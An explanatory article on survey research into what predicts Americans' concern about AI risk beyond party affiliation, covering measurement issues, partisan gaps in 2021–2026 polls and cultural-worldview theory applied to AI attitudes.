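# What predicts people's views on AI risk besides party: values, trust, religion and personality

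## How researchers measure worry about AI and what predicts it

Since about 2017, pollsters, political scientists and psychologists have used surveys and experiments to study how people judge the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and why their judgments differ. The dangers fall into two broad groups. Present harms are damage that AI already does or could soon do, such as job loss, bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 U.S. adults in June 2026, found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned.

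Party is a good predictor of Americans' opinions on many issues, but it has usually been a poor predictor of their views on AI. Gaps between Democrats and Republicans did appear on some AI questions in autumn 2026. Because party has predicted so little, researchers have tried other predictors, including cultural values, trust in institutions, religion and personality. A predictor is a trait or attitude that is statistically associated with an outcome, but it doesn't necessarily cause that outcome. Whether a predictor works depends heavily on which outcome the researcher chose.

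### Five outcomes

AI concern means how worried a person says they are about AI. It differs from seeing benefits in AI, trusting it, being willing to use it or wanting the government to regulate it. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) noted that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things.

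Four of the five questions below come from one questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025). The fifth comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Outcome | What the pollster asks | Asked by |
|---|---|---|
| AI concern | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes the person more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both | Pew Research Center |
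| Perceived benefit | How the person would "rate the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) for society as a whole" | Pew Research Center |
| Trust in AI | Whether AI will ever reach a point where "you would trust it to make important decisions for you" | Pew Research Center |
| Willingness to use | How willing the person is to "let artificial intelligence (AI) assist you" with daily tasks | Pew Research Center |
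| Support for regulation | Whether government regulation of AI so far has been "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

A nurse could, without contradicting herself, fear what AI will do to her children's schooling, use a chatbot to draft her emails, never let it choose a treatment, and oppose federal regulation of AI. She would score high on concern and willingness to use AI, but low on trust and support for regulation.

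People like her are common. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, reported the answers of the 5,023 adults who took the Pew survey. Half were more concerned than excited, and 73% would let AI assist them at least a little. Those shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of adults must belong to both groups. (Only 13% would let AI help "a lot", so the size of the willing public depends a good deal on where the analyst draws the line.)

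Trust is the hardest of the five to measure. *From tools to thieves* (2025) bases its trust score on statements that AI's output is accurate, that its effects on most people are positive and that it is safe to use. It scores willingness to rely on AI or share data with it separately. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organization at the University of Chicago, asks a narrower question about trust in "the information provided by AI". Among people who used AI every day, 80% trusted that information some or a lot, yet 31% expected AI to make American society worse. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) points out that using AI doesn't prove trust either, because people may routinely rely on a convenient chatbot and stay wary of its answers, especially when the stakes are higher.

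Support for regulation is also distinct from worry. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 83% of those who expected a "very negative" impact said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but so did 43% of those who expected a "very positive" one. The answer "too little" is also partly a judgment of the current government. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead measures whether people think AI "requires regulation". Someone satisfied with existing rules could strongly agree with that and still tell Annenberg that the government has done about the right amount.

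The same study had people rate AI as an opportunity or a risk on a single scale from 1 to 7, and many others use similar questions. On such a scale, a person who expects both enormous gains and enormous dangers ends up near the middle, as does a person who expects little of either. Separate questions about benefits and harms can distinguish the two. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 69.5% of American adults agreed that AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

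### Party, ideology, values and personality

Party is the simplest political predictor, but researchers still have to decide whether to count people who only lean toward a party as partisans. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 28% of adults called themselves Republicans and 27% Democrats. In a follow-up question, another 18% said they leaned Republican and 22% Democratic. Including leaners therefore raises the share of adults counted as partisans from 55% to 95%.

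Left-right identity is where people place themselves between left and right, or between liberal and conservative. It usually matches their party, but some Democrats are moderates and some conservatives support no party. Studies sometimes merge the two. For example, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a German telephone survey and sorted respondents into left, right and "other" by the party they meant to vote for, counting non-voters as "other".

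Values are more specific than party or left-right ideology. Two conservatives may disagree about whether government should restrain business or whether society needs clear ranks of authority, and a single left-right question doesn't measure that disagreement. Personality traits, such as a tendency to worry about everything, are more general and need not be political.

A value or trait predicts worry about AI "beyond party" only if it still does so among people of the same party. In a hypothetical sample of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 60 of the Democrats and 40 of the Republicans worry about AI. Within each party, people who trust the government and people who distrust it are equally likely to worry, but 80 of the Democrats distrust it, compared with only 30 of the Republicans. When the parties are combined, 55% of distrustful people worry, compared with 44% of trusting people. Distrust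 appears to predict worry, but only because distrustful people are more likely to be Democrats.

Regression, the standard statistical tool in this literature, makes such like-with-like comparisons for many variables at once. But it can overcorrect: if belief in free markets led someone to become a Republican, some of the belief's influence comes through party, and a model that holds party constant leaves that part out.

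### Correlation, β and explained variance

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. Squaring it gives the explained variance (R²), the share of the differences between people that a statistical model accounts for. In an invented survey where distrust of institutions and AI concern correlate at 0.20, distrust accounts for 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%, of the differences in AI concern. The other 96% reflects measurement error and everything else about these people.

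If distrust explains 4% of the variation in concern, it is nearly useless for predicting an individual's view, but it produces a difference between groups that a pollster would notice. Suppose concern is scored from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 points. A forecaster who guessed the average for everyone would typically miss by 2 points, and knowing each person's distrust would reduce that to 1.96. But if the sample is split in half on each measure and the scores follow the usual bell shape, about 56% of the more distrustful half would fall in the more worried half, compared with 44% of the less distrustful half.

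The standardized coefficient (β) is how many standard deviations the outcome shifts when the predictor rises by one, with the other measured variables held fixed. With one predictor, β equals the correlation, so here it is 0.20, or 0.4 points on the concern scale. Now add party to the model. Suppose party also correlates at 0.20 with concern, and at 0.50 with distrust. The β for distrust drops:

β = (0.20 − 0.20 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.13

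Party and distrust each explain 4% of the differences on their own, but together they explain only about 5.3% because they overlap. Distrust therefore adds about 1.3 points beyond party. A β is hard to interpret when a study doesn't name the other variables in the model.

Correlations are also small partly because people answer survey questions inconsistently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,241 people the same questions twice, about four months apart in 2026. Their answers on AI's expected impact on the country correlated with their earlier answers at 0.64, and their answers on local data centers at 0.55. Some of those people had changed their minds. But if all the inconsistency were noise, a true correlation of 0.25 between expected impact and a perfectly measured trait would appear as 0.20. Averaging several items reduces this noise, so a ten-item personality scale can show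 a stronger correlation than a one-item measure of ideology even if the underlying relationships are equally strong.

### Mediation, and what a single survey cannot settle

Many studies also propose mediation, in which a predictor (A) is linked to an outcome (C) through a third variable (B). The researcher estimates the link from A to B, then the link from B to C with A held fixed, and multiplies the two. For example, if one standard deviation more knowledge of AI goes with 0.30 standard deviations less anxiety, and one standard deviation more anxiety goes with 0.50 standard deviations more dislike of AI with knowledge held fixed, the indirect link is −0.30 × 0.50 = −0.15. Any remaining association between A and C is the direct link.

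A study of trainee teachers, *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, proposes that AI literacy affects anxiety, which in turn affects negative attitudes. The data come from a cross-sectional survey, which questions each person only once, so multiplying the coefficients for the two steps cannot distinguish this explanation from others. The same correlations would appear if people who dislike AI grew anxious about it and so avoided learning about it, or if general confidence with technology affected literacy, anxiety and attitudes alike.

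More elaborate models have the same problem. Cremaschi and colleagues drew a network of arrows between beliefs, but they had ruled out any arrows from opinions about AI to politics or demographics. That assumption is sensible, since few Germans in 2023 can have chosen a party because of AI, but it means that the direction of those arrows is not a finding. Questioning the same people repeatedly helps to show which attitude changed first. Randomly assigning people to read different arguments or descriptions does more to show cause, but researchers can't easily assign religion or personality in the same way.

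### Weak points in the evidence

The most familiar weakness is in the samples. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew approximates this by recruiting its panel from randomly chosen home addresses. Opt-in samples consist of people who volunteered for online surveys, often for pay. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% of 112 studies in a database covering 2014 to 2023 used online samples with no quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population. Only 18% used probability samples. People who take web surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology than their neighbors, which is a problem when the subject is AI. This bias distorts percentages most. Correlations are often less affected, but they can also be wrong if, for instance, distrustful people who fear AI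 don't join the panels.

Much of the research also covers the United States. Biały and colleagues found that 28.3% of the papers they reviewed covered it, three times the share that covered Germany, the next most common country. American party labels don't apply elsewhere, and a link between conservatism and some view of AI may hold only for American conservatives.

Many questions ask people to predict their reactions to things that have not happened to them. One item in the eight-item concern scale of *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) begins "Your health care provider is an AI robot" and then mentions a cancer diagnosis. Answers may reflect people's impressions of robots in films more than their views on diagnostic software. Dreksler and colleagues also caution that supporting a use of AI does not directly indicate an intention to use it. Some respondents have no opinion, but a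 survey without a "not sure" option records an answer from them anyway. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that as many as the low 20s per cent choose "not sure" on some AI questions.

What people mean by "AI" has also changed. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. In February 2026, 29% of Americans said chatbots were the kind of AI that first came to mind, and 8% said robots or science fiction. The share more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 under the new wording, and 52% by August 2023, so the new wording explains little of the rise. The release of ChatGPT, two weeks before the December 2022 survey, may explain more. If so, part of the rise comes from people judging a different kind of AI. Factors found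 to predict worry in 2018 may not predict worry about what people now call AI.

Even within one survey, the term used makes a difference. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of respondents chose one of the top two risk ratings for "AI", compared with 40.3% for "generative AI". Their description of AI mentioned self-driving cars, the military and the police, while they described generative AI as a tool for making text, images and music. The top two answers were also worded more strongly in the generative AI question, which by itself could account for some of the gap.

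The last weakness, which inflates results the most, is that some predictors contain the outcome. The AI Anxiety Scale, which *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes, includes the statement "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job". A researcher who used that scale to predict concern about AI and jobs would find a large β, mainly because the two measures overlap. Cremaschi and colleagues come close to this problem when they report that support for legal requirements on AI depends strongly on whether people find the European Union's AI rules strict enough. High reliability doesn't rule out the problem, since it shows only that answers to a scale's items are correlated with each other. A β of 0.50 from a scale that includes items about fear of AI can therefore be weaker evidence of what predicts worry than a β of 0.15 from a scale without such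 items. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, examined 51 studies of scales for attitudes toward AI and found that the scales differed so much in theory and structure that they may not measure the same thing, despite their shared label.

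## How strongly left-right identity predicts views on AI risk

Americans on the right were once somewhat warier of AI than Americans on the left. By 2025 the two sides were about equally concerned, and in September 2026 liberals and Democrats were more worried on several questions. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on what pollsters ask.

### Conservatives' discomfort with AI before ChatGPT

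Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, ran five online studies on whether conservatives are less willing to rely on AI. For the first, they recruited 400 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a description of AI that included fears that it will take jobs and that it could develop its own goals and hurt people. They then rated from 0 to 100 how risky it is to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driverless cars and in general, and how comfortable they would be doing so. They also rated how socially conservative they were.

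More conservative people were less comfortable with AI. With age, gender, income and education held fixed, β was −0.13 for medical diagnosis, −0.19 for driverless cars and −0.15 for AI in general. By itself, conservatism explained only 1% of the differences in comfort with medical AI, 2% with AI in general and 4% with driverless cars, although Castelo and Ward call it "a strong predictor of AI aversion". The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to −0.03 for medical diagnosis. Women were about 10 points less comfortable than men on all three questions, and adding gender and the other demographics raised the share of differences explained to 5–9%.

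Castelo and Ward proposed that conservatives are less comfortable relying on AI because they are more sensitive to threats and so see more risk in it. For driverless cars, perceived risk accounted for about −0.16 (0.21 × −0.76) of the total link of −0.20 between conservatism and comfort. For medical diagnosis, it accounted for about two-thirds of a smaller total. They acknowledge that these are correlations and that other models also fit them.

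But conservatism did not reliably predict how risky people found AI in general (β = 0.08, p = 0.11), which was the studies' closest measure of AI concern. The studies give better evidence that conservatives hesitated to let AI drive or make diagnoses than that they feared AI in general.

The next two studies support that narrower reading. This time Castelo and Ward described AI without mentioning its dangers. They asked 417 people how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, which a separate group had rated by how serious their consequences were. Conservatives trusted AI less with tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a disease, but not with tasks such as recommending music. Even for the serious tasks the link was weak (β = −0.04), with conservatism explaining less than 0.2% of the variation in answers. In the third study, they randomly assigned 502 people to judge either a driverless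 car or a music recommender. More conservative people saw more risk in the car (β = 0.27) but not in the music recommender (β = 0.04).

Castelo and Ward also tried to raise conservatives' support for AI with arguments suited to conservative morals. In the fourth study, participants read either that AI in healthcare would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity, or that it would make access to care fairer. Conservatives' average support was 6.76 after the purity argument and 6.51 after the fairness argument. The difference was not significant, but the comparison included only 54 conservatives and could easily have missed a modest effect. Liberals were less supportive after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness argument (7.90). For the last study, they recruited 200 self-described conservatives and added appeals to tradition and patriotic duty. Support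 was still nearly identical, at 6.23 with the conservative arguments and 6.26 with the liberal ones.

### Party and concern from 2021 to mid-2026

Pew's question about concern and excitement provides the longest record by party. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the difference was gone. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The Democratic share had climbed from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by 9 points after 2023. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.)

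This is a problem for the idea that conservatives fear AI because they are more sensitive to threats. A lasting trait should have kept them more concerned than liberals as AI grew more capable. Either the trait matters only for narrower questions, such as whether to ride in a driverless car, or something else outweighed it.

Other researchers also found the parties close in 2025. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, describes a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from that April in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI will threaten the future of humanity. The gap was wider on strict government regulation, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported. After Eichen and colleagues controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology, party had no significant effect on support for regulation.

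Controlling for ideology is a poor way to test whether left and right differ, because liberals and conservatives may disagree even if a moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican agree. The result suggests that party predicts little beyond what ideology does, but it doesn't show how much ideology itself matters.

Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked Americans about 16 concerns, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. Travis M. dates the study to October 2025 in a technical report. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The regression, which also included demographics, explained 8% of the differences in concern.

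In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people about several outcomes, and the party gap varied widely. In June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. That difference is within the margin of error, which is roughly 7 points for a comparison of the two parties. Age mattered more: 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. But on regulation the parties were far apart, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. (Part of that gap may be distrust of the current government, since Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found Democrats more doubtful of its ability to regulate AI.)

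In Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted more AI regulation, a gap of 24 points. Commentators have sometimes mistaken majorities in both parties for agreement between them. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* described the gap in this survey as shrinking "to almost nothing".

Annenberg also asked what AI would do to 13 areas of life, covering some in spring and the rest in summer. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm in all 13, by margins ranging from 4 points for medical research to 21 points for the environment. The gap was 16 points for jobs, 15 for the economy, and 9 for both privacy and children's safety online. The widest gaps were on subjects the parties argued about before AI. Among people with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried that they could lose work to AI, ScienceBlog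 reported.

Democrats and Republicans also differed in whether they rated AI as good or bad by spring 2026, before the autumn gaps. In a poll from late February and early March, 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 33% of Republicans viewed AI negatively (reported in The Greek Courier, 2026).

### The polls of September 2026

In an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults a few days later, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

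Yet similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be extremely or very important priorities for the government. About 8 in 10 adults overall said so about each. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm.

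These answers are compatible, because a person who is content with the current pace of AI can still want humans to stay in control of it. When 80% of people call something important, the parties have little room to differ. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards and 9% opposed them, so the same limit applies there.

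A strict cutoff such as "very serious" leaves more room for the parties to differ. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) used a loose cutoff, counting everyone who found AI at least somewhat risky for society, which included 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans. But cutoffs can't be the whole explanation, because the parties were also close on the strictest answer about AI's national impact in Annenberg's summer survey, where 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans chose "very negative".

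Asking about a politician widens the gap far more than changing the cutoff in any way. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted in mid-September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 4% of Democrats approved of President Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans.

### Whether the direction has reversed

Comparing Castelo and Ward's results with the September polls can't show whether left and right have traded places, because the questions differed. Castelo and Ward asked about comfort with relying on AI, AP-NORC about the pace of development, and YouGov about the seriousness of risks. A conservative could dislike driverless cars in 2021 and be satisfied with the pace of AI development in 2026 without changing her mind. Finding out whether opinions have changed would require asking the same question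 at different times.

Pew changed the wording of its question after 2021, so the safest comparison is between 2023 and 2025. In that time, a Republican lead in concern of about 13 points became a Democratic lead of 1 point, more because Republican concern fell than because Democratic concern rose. Pew asked again in June 2026, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age, not party. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. Young Americans lean Democratic, so age may explain part of any new party gap.

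Annenberg's two surveys also used identical questions, and the parties did not diverge. Between spring and summer 2026, the partisan gap on AI's national impact went from 7 points to 5, and the gap on regulation went from 24 to 22. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. If the parties moved apart on these questions in 2026, they did so after mid-July.

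The best evidence of a reversal concerns human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. If the 2026 question used the same words, as the comparison implies, a 3-point conservative lead became a 17-point liberal lead, and almost all of the change was among liberals. These figures compare ideologies, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans may differ. When YouGov asked separately about any technology ending humanity, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

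Opinions of AI companies have also changed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties viewed these companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats had almost no favorable view of them by 2026. There are no earlier results by party for identically worded versions of the September questions on pace and very serious risks. No one seems to have repeated Castelo and Ward's questions either, so conservatives may still be less comfortable than liberals with letting AI drive or diagnose.

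### How much the gaps explain

A gap in percentage points can be converted into a correlation and compared with Castelo and Ward's figures. If the two groups are equally large and p is the average of their two percentages, written as a fraction, then

r = gap / (2 × √(p × (1 − p)))

For AP-NORC's question on pace, p is 0.65 and the gap is 0.22, so r ≈ 0.23 and the explained variance is about 5%. The table shows the same calculation for the other results, excluding independents and moderates. Yes-or-no answers discard information, so these figures probably understate the link slightly compared with answers on a 100-point scale.

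| Question | Source | Date | Gap in points | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 2023 | 13 (Republicans higher) | 1.7% |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | June 2025 | 1 (Democrats higher) | under 0.1% |
| AI will threaten humanity | Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | 7 (Democrats higher) | 0.5% |
| Negative impact on the US | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 5 (Democrats higher) | 0.3% |
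| Too little regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 22 (Democrats higher) | 5.7% |
| AI could end humanity | YouGov | September 2026 | 17 (liberals higher) | 2.9% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | September 2026 | 22 (Democrats higher) | 5.3% |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov | September 2026 | 24 (Democrats higher) | 6.0% |

Sorting is the degree to which opinions line up with party or left-right identity. Americans' views are still weakly sorted on whether AI is risky at all, whether its overall impact will be negative, and whether humans should keep control of it. Their views are now more strongly sorted on how fast AI is moving, how serious its risks are, and whether the government has regulated it enough. Liberals and conservatives now also differ clearly on the risk of extinction, though by less than on those three questions. These judgments rest on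 polls taken before the November 2026 midterm elections.

Even the widest of these gaps explains only about 6% of the differences between people. Income can explain more. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. By the same formula, that 30-point gap explains about 9% of the differences.

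Independents don't fit a simple left-right pattern either. They fell between the parties in the Economist/YouGov poll, as they usually would if worry rose steadily from right to left. But in April, Fox News (2026) found that 64% of independents viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 61% of Democrats. Independents were also the most negative group in Annenberg's summer survey, at 46%, though it included only 157 of them. Some people who reject both parties may distrust AI for reasons that have little to do with left and right.

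### Outside the United States

There is little evidence on how left-right identity relates to views on AI risk outside the United States. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it, but national averages don't show whether left and right differ within a country. The German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analyzed doesn't separate ideology from party. A seven-country experiment measured support for regulation, which also depends on beliefs about free markets, rather than worry about AI. American results are a poor guide to other countries because the link between ideology and fear of extinction changed so much in the United States in about three years.

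## Cultural worldviews: individualism, hierarchy and equality

A cultural worldview is a general preference for how society is organized, such as around individual freedom or clear ranks of authority. Worldview scales measure these preferences separately, while a left-right scale combines them. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that these preferences shape which dangers people notice.

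### Two dimensions of social order

Douglas described societies along two dimensions, which she called group and grid. People depend on one another in a strong-group society, and compete and fend for themselves in a weak-group one. In a high-grid society, sex, family, age or office determines who may do what, while in a low-grid society nobody is barred from a role for these reasons.

Turning this into survey questions proved difficult. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, wrote a separate scale for each worldview, so one person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory makes no clear prediction about such a person. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, presents an alternative built on two scales, each running between a pair of opposites. People rate their agreement with statements like these:

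| Worldview | What the person favors | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | People look after themselves without interference | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Communitarianism | People share responsibility for one another | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |
| Hierarchy | Rank and role determine rights and duties | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." |
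| Egalitarianism | No group stands above another | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |

### From a preferred order to a perceived danger

The theory starts from the fact that calling an activity dangerous gives people a reason to restrict it and to blame whoever does it. A warning about factory smoke threatens the owner's freedom to run the factory and the reputation of the officials who approved it. Risk claims therefore strengthen some ways of organizing society and weaken others.

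Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people accept the risk claims that support their preferred social order and dismiss the rest. Individualists doubt warnings about industry because believing them would lead to restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists doubt such warnings because the warnings imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarian communitarians already see industry as a source of inequality and selfishness, so they readily believe it is also harmful.

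Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people's beliefs match their values because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Many social scientists reject such explanations because a belief's usefulness to a way of life doesn't show how individuals come to hold it. Kahan's version, called cultural cognition, relies on individual psychology instead. A rancher who came to fear climate change could lose his neighbors' respect, so he adopts the view common among them without noticing. He then looks for evidence that supports it and finds that evidence more convincing. As a result, two people with opposed values can read the same balanced article and disagree more than before.

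Cultural theory predicts that people will worry about some risks and dismiss others, depending on their worldview. Kahan's example is the cowboy in the old Marlboro advertisements, who isn't worried about the methane from his cattle but fears that social deviance will bring disorder. The theory does little to explain people who worry about everything because they are anxious in general.

### The record on other technologies

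In a survey of 1,800 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that egalitarian communitarians were more concerned about climate change, nuclear waste and air pollution than hierarchical individualists were. Kahan reports that worldviews explained these differences better than education, income, personality or political ideology did. Worldviews also accounted for the "white male effect", the tendency of white men to rate most dangers lower than women and minorities do. On environmental risks, the gap came entirely from white men with hierarchical values.

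An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, comes closer to the case of AI because about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the technology. Kahan and colleagues gave some participants balanced information about its risks and benefits and gave others none. Using a statistical model, they estimated that without the information, 61% of hierarchical individualists and the same share of egalitarian communitarians saw more benefit than risk. With it, the estimates were 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians.

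Large companies build AI for profit, and warnings about it usually come with calls for regulation. If attitudes therefore follow the same pattern as those on nuclear power and climate change, egalitarian communitarians should worry about AI most and hierarchical individualists least. Hierarchists should be especially comfortable with the police and the army using AI. If the nanotechnology result also applies, the gaps between these groups should be small while AI is unfamiliar and widen as people learn about it.

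### A test on AI in spring 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) tested whether cultural worldviews predict attitudes toward AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 3,524 US adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and region, and 425 master's students finishing an AI course at Georgia Tech. They call the students experts, and most worked in technology, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI.

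Participants first answered four questions on each of four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and skepticism about technology. They then read a short definition of AI and answered five questions about it: whether it would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, whether people should use it, whether people should manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it. Next, they answered the same five questions about particular applications: predictive policing, automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalized content and autonomous weapons. Each application came with a two-sentence description giving one argument for and one against. The students judged all six applications, and each member of the public judged three.

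The study shows how values relate to perceived benefit, support for use and support for regulation. It did not measure how worried people were, so it provides only indirect evidence about concern over AI.

The students supported the use of AI more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also less individualistic, less risk-averse, less skeptical of technology and more egalitarian. Yet the two groups supported government regulation equally. The students overwhelmingly backed medical AI, self-driving cars and automated work, but were wary of weapons, predictive policing and personalized content. The public gave similar answers about all six.

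Some results fit the theory. Conservative respondents were less supportive of AI in general, much as Castelo and Ward had found, but more supportive of predictive policing and autonomous weapons, which serve order and authority. Individualists were also more supportive of using AI, as they are of most technologies.

### What the explained variance shows

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the public sample with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. In it, demographics and values affect perceived benefit, and all three affect support. They then refitted the model twice, once without any paths from values to the five outcomes and once without the paths from perceived benefit to support. The table gives the explained variance (R²) each time.

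| Outcome | Full model | No paths from values | No paths from perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 0.274 | 0.134 | 0.552 |
| AI will benefit society | 0.262 | 0.110 | 0.544 |
| People should use AI | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.774 |
| People should manage AI carefully | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.220 |
| The government should regulate AI | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.190 |

Removing the paths from values cuts the R² for regulation by more than half, from 0.201 to 0.084, but barely changes the R² for use. Values are still related to support for use, because they help predict who expects to benefit from AI, and people who expect to benefit usually want it used. The R² for use barely changes because perceived benefit stays in the model and carries most of the same information as values.

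In an invented example with one value, the value has a coefficient of 0.40 on perceived benefit, perceived benefit has a coefficient of 0.65 on support for use, and the value has a direct coefficient of 0.10 on support. The correlation between the value and support is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.36, so the value by itself explains 13% of the differences in support. But perceived benefit by itself explains 47.6%, and adding the value raises that by less than one percentage point.

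Whether people expect to gain from AI only weakly predicts whether they want the government to regulate it, and removing the paths from perceived benefit lowers the R² only from 0.201 to 0.190. Values predict support for regulation more directly, and perceived benefit can't substitute for them, so the model loses much of its explanatory power without them.

The figures for support for use need caution. Removing a predictor from an ordinary regression can't raise the explained variance, but here the R² for use jumps to 0.774 without the paths from perceived benefit. This kind of model is fitted to reproduce all the correlations in the data at once, so without those paths it probably overstated the role of values to account for the close link between benefit and use. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise caution about this R² because their full model fitted support for use poorly. The result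 for regulation is more stable.

Even there, the drop of 0.117 comes from removing all four values together, including skepticism about technology, so it doesn't measure the influence of Douglas and Wildavsky's two dimensions alone. The skepticism scale includes the statement that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is already close to an opinion about AI.

### Why egalitarians favored AI

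Egalitarians usually support new technologies less than other people do, but in this survey they expected more personal benefit from AI and were more willing to see it used. Among the public, they also supported autonomous weapons more. People who disliked risk in everyday life supported AI more too, again contrary to the usual pattern.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken hierarchies they consider unfair. Someone who believes managers favor applicants like themselves might prefer that a computer make hiring decisions. But the survey didn't ask people why they supported AI, and the explanation depends on egalitarians having heard little about biased algorithms. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that developers increasingly recognized such bias as a serious problem, and that learning about it lowers people's opinion of the systems.

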